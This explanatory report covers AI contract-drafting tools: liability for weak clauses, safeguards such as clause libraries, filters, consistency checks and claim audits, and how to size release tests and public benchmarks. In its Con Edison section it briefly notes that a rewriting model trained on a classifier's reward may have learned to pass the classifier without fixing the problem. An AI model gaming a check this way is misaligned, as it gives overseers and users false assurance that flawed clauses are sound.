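In March 2026, the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a claim she had already settled. Like *Torres*, the dispute is about court papers, and the party complaining is the user's opponent. A bill introduced in the New York Senate in 2025, S7263, would have let users sue over chatbot answers that would count as unlicensed professional practice if a person gave them. Telling users that they were talking to a machine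 would not have been a defence.

Stricter rules would also have drawbacks. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Engstrom says that licensing protects people from bad legal services but can restrict access and prop up lawyers' earnings. If vendors responded to liability by refusing to draft contracts, some users would hire a lawyer, but others would go back to free templates or do without a written contract.

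The EU AI Act does not fill the gap. The justice entry in its high-risk list covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems for out-of-court dispute resolution. Private contract drafting is not on the list. The employment entry might cover a tool that decides the terms on which a company engages its workers, but probably not one that only writes up terms the employer has chosen. General chatbots must make clear that they are AI, but this does little to help users who already know that get a sound clause.

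The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a buyer who loses money only because of a bad liability cap can't claim under them.

### When the user had no lawyer

Courts tend to be lenient with people who misuse AI while representing themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) describes an Oklahoma worker, Oscar Brownfield, whose AI-assisted filing cited invented cases. The other side asked for $7,000, but the judge fined Brownfield $500. Some tribunals set out the rules in plain language. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Can I use AI tools in evidence and arguments?* warns people not to rely on chatbots for legal reasoning and forbids them to submit invented cases.

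A judge can't be as generous about a contract as about a fine. Reducing a fine costs the other party little, but ignoring the buyer's badly chosen cap would take 70,000 from a seller who may only have accepted the buyer's draft. The seller might also have set the price assuming the cap was valid.

The café owner therefore has less protection, because nobody competent checked the clause before signature, and afterwards there is no lawyer to sue and little to recover from the vendor. Even a good legal argument may be useless for smaller losses. If the clause costs the owner 3,000 and a lawyer would charge 5,000 to contest it, it makes more sense to pay the 3,000.

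## Safeguards: what evaluation and deployment controls can do

Someone who signs a weak clause can seldom recover the loss, so it is best to deal with the clause before signing. A company that runs a drafting tool can add controls at several points, from the collection of clauses the tool searches to the screen the user reads. Researchers have tested some of these controls separately, but nobody seems to have measured whether any of them keeps weak clauses out of signed contracts.

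### Before search: an approved library

The simplest control is to let the tool search only a library of clauses that a competent person has approved. The library should record each clause's source, date, governing law, reviewer and the side it favours, because a user often can't work these out from the wording. For example, a clause that caps liability at the amount "paid" can stay in the library if it is labelled as favouring sellers, so that the tool can avoid offering it to buyers.

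An old contract still needs this review even if it was signed. Spellbook, which sells contract review software, ran its product on 3,019 signed contracts from EDGAR, one of the two sources of ACORD's clauses. Its *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* reports 3,661 drafting issues. One loan agreement gave the borrowing limit as $1,560,000 in words and $1,750,000 in figures. Spellbook rated only 94 of the issues as high-risk, and these were most common in agreements to buy notes, shares or assets. It calls its figures a minimum because it used a cautious setting, but it gives no false-alarm rate, so some of the issues may not be real. Spellbook also checked only for drafting mistakes, so it would not have flagged a clearly worded cap that was terrible for the buyer.

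A library may also hold several versions of the same contract. In Legal Futures' *AI can interrogate your contracts* (2026), Catherine Carroll of the document software company iManage describes a contract changed at the last minute before signing, which left three versions all saved as "final". An AI agent cannot tell which one binds the parties. Carroll recommends keeping signed agreements in one repository and recording each document's status (draft, signed, lapsed or replaced) in a separate field instead of the file name. For old files, Carroll advises starting with high-value contracts. iManage sells this kind of software and the article reports no test, but the advice is sensible. A clause library could use a similar status field to withdraw bad clauses.

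Approval doesn't guarantee that a clause is sound, since almost any law firm would have approved the pari passu clause before 2000. A café owner also has no library of approved clauses and nobody to build one, so the vendor would have to build it.

### During search: separate scores for relevance and quality

Suppose a tool scores each clause from 0 to 1 for relevance and for quality, and ranks clauses by the average. A clause with 0.95 for relevance and 0.40 for quality averages 0.675 and ranks above one with 0.70 and 0.60. Requiring a quality score of at least 0.5 would exclude the first clause. When no clause meets the minimum, the tool should show none and explain why. Within the quality score, the worst-score rule from Narayanan and Singh's tests would prevent clear wording from making up for a missing exception.

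A trustworthy quality score is hard to produce. *Cascading Circle Loss* grades clauses only for relevance, and it uses language models to assign the grades partly because even experts disagree about which clauses are "directly applicable" and which are merely "strongly related". Experts would probably disagree at least as much about quality.

*Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, published in November 2025 by New York University and the utility company Con Edison, describes the closest thing to a tested quality score. Its system predicts whether Con Edison would accept a proposed change to a contract provision. The company supplied only 24 examples, selected to show acceptable and unacceptable changes. The researchers inferred the other labels from 20 negotiated contracts, treating a provision as unacceptable if the negotiators had edited it and as acceptable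 if they had left it alone even though it differed from the company's template. A bad term that the negotiators overlooked would therefore be labeled acceptable.

The classifier was right about 84.7% of 430 real revisions. Calling every revision acceptable would have scored 66.7%. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.889, and together the two figures imply roughly these results:

| | Classifier accepted | Classifier rejected |
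|---|---|---|
| 287 acceptable revisions | 264 | 23 |
| 143 unacceptable revisions | 43 | 100 |

The classifier let through about 30% of the unacceptable revisions. As a filter, it would have cut their share from 33% to 14%. Its true performance is probably somewhat worse, because the researchers used real revisions to generate and filter its synthetic training examples.

The system also rewrites provisions that the classifier rejects. The classifier accepted 81.9% of the rewrites, but it also supplied the reward signal used to train the model that wrote them, so the model may have learned to pass the classifier without fixing the underlying problem. The researchers acknowledge that their system has trouble with small changes such as a higher budget or a later deadline, so it may also miss the similarly small difference between "paid" and "paid or payable".

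### Filters for outdated and inapplicable texts

A clause can also be good but out of date, or written for another country's law. The best evidence on filtering by date and jurisdiction comes from work on Chinese government rules. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepKnown, a commercial system that answers questions about these rules and has run in its current form since January 2026. When a document enters the collection, a model extracts details such as the issuer, dates and region, and people review them. The software also records which documents replace which. Before ranking, it removes documents that are no longer in force or don't cover the user's case. If the date were only one factor in the ranking, an outdated document could still rank highly because its wording closely matched the question.

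On 200 questions over about 73,000 documents, DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100. Google's Gemini File Search, a ready-made service used without such filters, scored 88.1. The 95% interval for the difference is 5.7 to 13.8 points. The systems also used different language models and indexes, so the filters may explain only part of the difference. Up to four points of the difference come from eight Google responses that automatically scored zero because they were empty or cited nothing. Seven other Google answers scored zero because they were wrong, although they cited 13 documents on average. One gave an allowance for doctoral graduates as 80,000 yuan instead of the 200,000 set by the rule.

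If the software extracts a date wrongly, a strict filter can hide the right document. DeepKnown therefore excludes documents only when confidence in the extracted details is high, and otherwise uses those details only to adjust the ranking. If too little evidence remains, it relaxes the filters one at a time, and if that fails, it declines to answer. The test hardly covered refusals because every question had a source document in the collection.

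A similar filter for clauses could use the governing law, the favoured party and the approval status. But while governments announce when they repeal a rule, nobody announces when a court ruling or a new statute makes a clause unsafe to use. Someone has to notice and change the clause's status.

### After generation: checks on the draft

Software can find some drafting defects without AI. Contract Tools' *Checking for Drafting Errors* lists the faults its program checks for, including capitalised terms that are undefined or defined more than once. A similar program can report cross-references to sections that don't exist. However, these programs can't assess whether a definition is good, so they would not flag the earlier cap at "the Fees", a term that covered only the previous month's payments.

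A language model could catch this if it were given the definition, but search often fails to retrieve it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) found that a search over commercial contracts retrieved the relevant definition for only 29% to 44% of questions. One distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in an exhibit. Without that definition, a model wrongly answered that the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that wasn't listed.

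The models' answers gave little sign that a definition was missing. On questions with invented vocabularies, a version of DeepSeek repeated 41% of its wrong answers in all ten further attempts. When a text gave a common word a special meaning, the model's stated confidence identified its errors no better than chance. Supplying the definition fixed most errors on the invented questions but only about half of those on real contracts. Some of the contract errors may not have been errors, since two models used to check the answer key supported it for only 13 of 20 contract questions. Still, the obvious precaution is to attach the definition of every capitalised term to any clause the tool retrieves.

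Other checks test for contradictions between clauses. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues, 2025) translates company sale agreements into logic and uses a solver to test whether all the clauses can hold at once. In its example, the sale closes on day 28. The buyer then has 14 days to make a warranty claim, the seller has another 28 to fix the problem, and damages are due within 14 more, which runs to day 84. But another clause bars warranty claims from day 70. The method gives a definite answer, but a person must first translate the contract by hand. It also can't flag a cap at the amount "paid", because that cap doesn't contradict any other clause.

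Language models can look for contradictions without this translation, as long as a single model reads the whole contract. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted 16 contradictions in four long documents. In a software licence, for example, one section capped an indemnity and another removed the cap for data breaches. Fukui then divided each document among five AI agents and combined their reports. Every model that could find the contradictions when working alone lost at least two-thirds of its detection rate when the document was divided. In a follow-up on two of the documents, which gave the two halves of each contradiction to different agents, a single agent found 87.5% of the contradictions and the divided team found 15%. A large drop was to be expected from that design, but users of commercial tools often can't see whether the software divides their contract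 in the same way.

A checker can also get a high detection rate by raising too many alarms. *Better Call CLAUSE* planted faults in more than 7,500 contracts. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 95.8% of one group of commercial contracts with missing terms, but only about half of its alarms in that test were right. It would have done about as well by flagging every contract. That model is old, and current ones are probably much better. Still, a vendor that publishes a detection rate should also publish the false-alarm rate.

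Claim auditing compares each statement in a text with the source it cites. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same language model twice, first to answer a legal question and then, in a separate session, to audit the answer. The auditor receives the question, the sources and the answer, but not the reasoning behind the answer, so it can't just adopt that reasoning, though it may still be biased towards text from the same model. Two annotators with legal training checked a sample of the audits. They agreed with 80% of the auditor's flags, and the auditor had flagged 88% of the claims they questioned.

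The auditor would probably catch less than 88% of questionable claims in ordinary use. The sample contained equal numbers of claims from each of the auditor's four verdicts, so it had passed only a quarter of them. The published rates imply that the annotators agreed with each other on 35 of the passed claims and questioned 11 of those. If the auditor instead passed four claims in five, it would catch only about 40% of the questionable ones, though 35 claims are too few for a precise estimate.

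The audits also did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers used a strict version of the audit to decide whether the model had to rewrite its answer, the share of correct, properly cited answers fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. An audit therefore seems more useful as notes for a reader than as an automatic gate. Either way, it would pass a faithful copy of a bad clause, as other tests of faithfulness do.

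### At the screen: sources, warnings and referral

The screen should show which clause the draft came from, which side that clause favours, who approved it and what the AI changed. DeepKnown links each statement to the provision that supports it, and puts a notice at the top of every answer telling readers to check the original. Wang, Jin and colleagues did not test whether readers check. Given how the students in the flight simulator behaved, a notice that never changes will probably have little effect.

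A specific warning in plain language might work better. For the liability cap, it could say, "If the seller lets you down before you have paid much, you can recover only what you have paid so far." A café owner can understand this without knowing what a liability cap is, and can compare it with the payment schedule. But the tool has to detect the problem before it can write such a warning, and users would learn to ignore all warnings if they saw too many.

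The tool can also send clauses to a lawyer when its confidence is low. In the Con Edison system, the classifier tended to have low confidence when it was wrong, so experts could review those cases. Confidence is a poor guide to errors when a definition is missing, but a better one when the definition is supplied. Wu and Xiao tested a model called Jev that reports its own confidence. Given one wrong and one right answer about a contract, the chance that Jev had lower confidence in the wrong one rose from 64% to 87% after it received an explanation of the term. A tool should therefore retrieve definitions before using confidence to decide which clauses need review.

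It is safer to refer some types of clause to a lawyer, however confident the model is. At Con Edison, 75% of the unacceptable revisions concerned a handful of provisions, such as indemnities, deadlines and insurance. A small business could pay a lawyer to read three clauses instead of thirty. This won't help someone who can't afford even that, and the lawyer might miss a problem that depends on one of the other 27 clauses.

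### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only a finished clause may ask whether it covers the right subject and reads well. A relevant but weak clause passes on both counts. To catch it, the reviewer would need to see:

- which side the client is on, with the price and the payment dates
- the full text of every definition and section that the clause refers to
- the original clause, with the AI's changes marked
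- two or three better-rated clauses written for the same side
- a list of the exceptions that such clauses usually contain

The better-rated clauses are probably the most useful item on the list. "Paid" looks fine alone, but a reader who sees it next to "paid or payable" will wonder why the wording differs. The list of exceptions is meant to catch missing terms, which are hard to notice because there is no wording on the page to question. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) reports that general AI models also have trouble noticing missing terms. For example, they tended to accept a confidentiality agreement that never defined the purpose for sharing the information.

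Reviewers should probably give their own opinion before they see the AI's, because automation bias is a risk for experts too. A firm can also measure the last step in the chain of risk directly by slipping clauses with known defects into the review queue and counting how many its reviewers catch. The published studies of AI drafting haven't tested any of these ideas with contract reviewers. Comparing five texts also takes much longer than reading one, so it may be practical only for the most important clauses.

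### How many queries a release test needs

Before releasing a tool, a vendor should test it, and the test has to be larger than one might expect. Suppose a tool succeeds on 60% of 57 queries, the number in ACORD's test set. Success could mean that the first clause shown has at least four stars. If the queries are a random sample of what users ask, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 57) ≈ 0.13

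The true success rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 73%. This range matters to a buyer because at 47% the tool would fail more often than it succeeds.

| Number of queries | Margin of error at 60% |
|---|---|
| 57 | 13 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 369 | 5 points |

The result is even less informative about a single type of clause. Even if a tool succeeded on all of ACORD's six or so indemnity queries, its true success rate on indemnities could be as low as 54%. Reducing the margin of error to five percentage points in each of the nine categories would take about 3,300 queries, and lawyers would have to rate several clauses for each query.

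Testing a tool against a pass mark takes fewer queries. If it succeeds on 29 indemnity queries in a row, the vendor can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 90%. But this test rejects many good tools. One that is right 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of passing.

Small tests are common in legal AI. *LawCompass* (2026), a legal research system, scored 79% for the relevance of its top five results, and a simpler version scored 76%. The test had 20 queries with five results each, so the difference is about three passages out of 100.

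### Users' own queries, clause types and updates

A large test can still mislead if it uses the wrong queries. *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026), a study of a commercial legal search system, notes that real queries often describe a problem informally, in words the law doesn't use. A tool for café owners should be tested on queries that café owners typed, including vague ones and requests for clauses the law doesn't allow. Query expansion may help with the vague ones, but the test should cover the whole system, including any wrong guesses about what the user meant.

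Vendors should also report results for each type of clause, since an average can hide the failures that matter most. In a medical example from *There is no free benchmark*, by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, an AI system for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays scored 0.87 overall on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.77 for patients who had not yet been treated and were in the most danger. A drafting tool could similarly do well on notice clauses and badly on liability caps. Measuring precision at several star ratings, as Wang and colleagues did for three, four and five stars, helps to locate the problem. A tool that scores well at three stars and badly at four finds the right subject but ranks quality poorly, so the vendor should work on the ranking.

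The test should run more than once, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Qian and colleagues' system gave correct, properly cited answers to 70.8% of questions on one run, but only 46.0% of questions got such an answer, with the same conclusion, on all five runs. A user who asks once can't tell whether another run would have given a different answer.

Vendors should repeat the test after every update, because even a change that sounds harmless can make the tool much worse. In the Con Edison project, the search model put the right text first 56.0% of the time. Adding a popular off-the-shelf reranker cut this to 12.3%. Training the reranker on several grades of similarity raised the figure to 58.9%, but training it on yes-or-no labels raised it only to 51.2%, which was still below the search model alone.

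### Public tests and vendors' tests

Most buyers can't run tests like these, and most vendors don't publish them. Guha and colleagues, writing in the journal PNAS in July 2026, argue that legal AI needs public benchmarks and institutions to run them. They point out that a test designer's many choices, such as which tasks, examples, scoring methods and products to use, can change the result. For example, Paxton AI advertised accuracy above 94% on a Stanford benchmark, but the task was so easy that simple word-counting programs score almost perfectly on it. After Magesh and colleagues reported an error rate of one in three for Westlaw's tool, Thomson Reuters said that its own tests showed a rate of about 10%. Without Thomson Reuters' test questions, outsiders can't tell why the figures differ.

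Guha and colleagues conclude that no existing group is well placed to do the job alone:

| Who might run the tests | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Money and technical skill | Can choose tasks that flatter their product |
| Law firms and other buyers | See how people use the tools | Have a reason to keep results from competitors |
| Academics | Independence and technical skill | Little money and limited access to products |
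| Regulators and other public bodies | A duty to the public | Little technical expertise |

Proposals for testing these products depend on the budget. With plenty of money, an independent body could test products regularly on private data, as the US standards agency NIST does for face recognition. With less, vendors, buyers, academics and regulators could share the work. With very little, funders could pay for a few narrow tests, starting with tools for people who can't afford a lawyer, since they are the least able to judge the tools themselves. A test of clauses for small businesses would fit well among these narrow tests.

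The case for public testing is strong, but such testing has practical difficulties. Developers can train on any test questions that are published, and outsiders can't check those that aren't, so an institution could publish some examples and keep the rest secret. Lawyers also have no agreed measure of a good contract. Rating each clause for a stated deal and side would help, though the 21% disagreement among ACORD's lawyers suggests that they would still disagree about some ratings. An annual test would also fall behind products that change every few weeks, so vendors would still have to run their own tests.

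Vendors have the resources to run detailed benchmarks, but they also have an incentive to favor their own products. In a 2026 benchmark, LegalOn compared 11 AI systems on 21 detailed contract requirements and ranked itself first. The general models received the whole contract and all the requirements in a single prompt, while LegalOn's product checked each requirement separately. LegalOn says most in-house teams use general models with a single prompt, which may be true. But a customer could also give a general model one requirement at a time, and the benchmark doesn't show whether LegalOn would still rank first.

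Thomson Reuters' test of its CoCounsel product is closer to real work. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's answers to 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours. They preferred its answer to an expert's on nearly 40% of the tasks. The attorneys judged correctness, completeness, readability and overall fitness for use, while automated tests checked for features that got worse after a change. The design is good, and the result is impressive if the reviews were fair. However, Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, and the post gives no competitor's score. Its sample task is a litigation memo, so the result is weak evidence of how well CoCounsel chooses clauses.

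### Tracing a clause after signature

Some weak clauses will get through every check, and others will become weak when a court interprets them. In *Wood v Capita*, the court ruled that an indemnity didn't cover losses the company had reported itself. If a court ruled the same way on a common indemnity, any company that had used the wording would need to know which of its contracts contain it.

The library can give each version of a clause a permanent number. The drafting tool then records that number whenever it puts the clause into a draft, and the contract system keeps it with the signed copy. Carroll recommends logging what every AI agent retrieves and for whom. This helps, but a tool may retrieve ten clauses and use only one, so the log also needs to show which clause ended up in the contract.

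Negotiation may have changed the wording, but a text comparison like the one Anderson and Manns used on merger agreements could find edited copies, including those in contracts that predate the log. A person would still have to read the matches, because the two or three words that differ might fix the problem.

Confidentiality rules also often prevent vendors from seeing what their customers draft, but vendors could publish the number of a withdrawn clause so that customers can search their own files for it. This would not help someone who pasted a chatbot's answer into a document, because the answer has no number to search for and the chatbot's provider has no practical way to find the contract.

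After finding the clause, the buyer also needs the seller's agreement to amend it, and a seller whose liability is capped at the amount "paid" has little reason to agree. The buyer can at least ask for a better cap at renewal and avoid relying on the old one until then.
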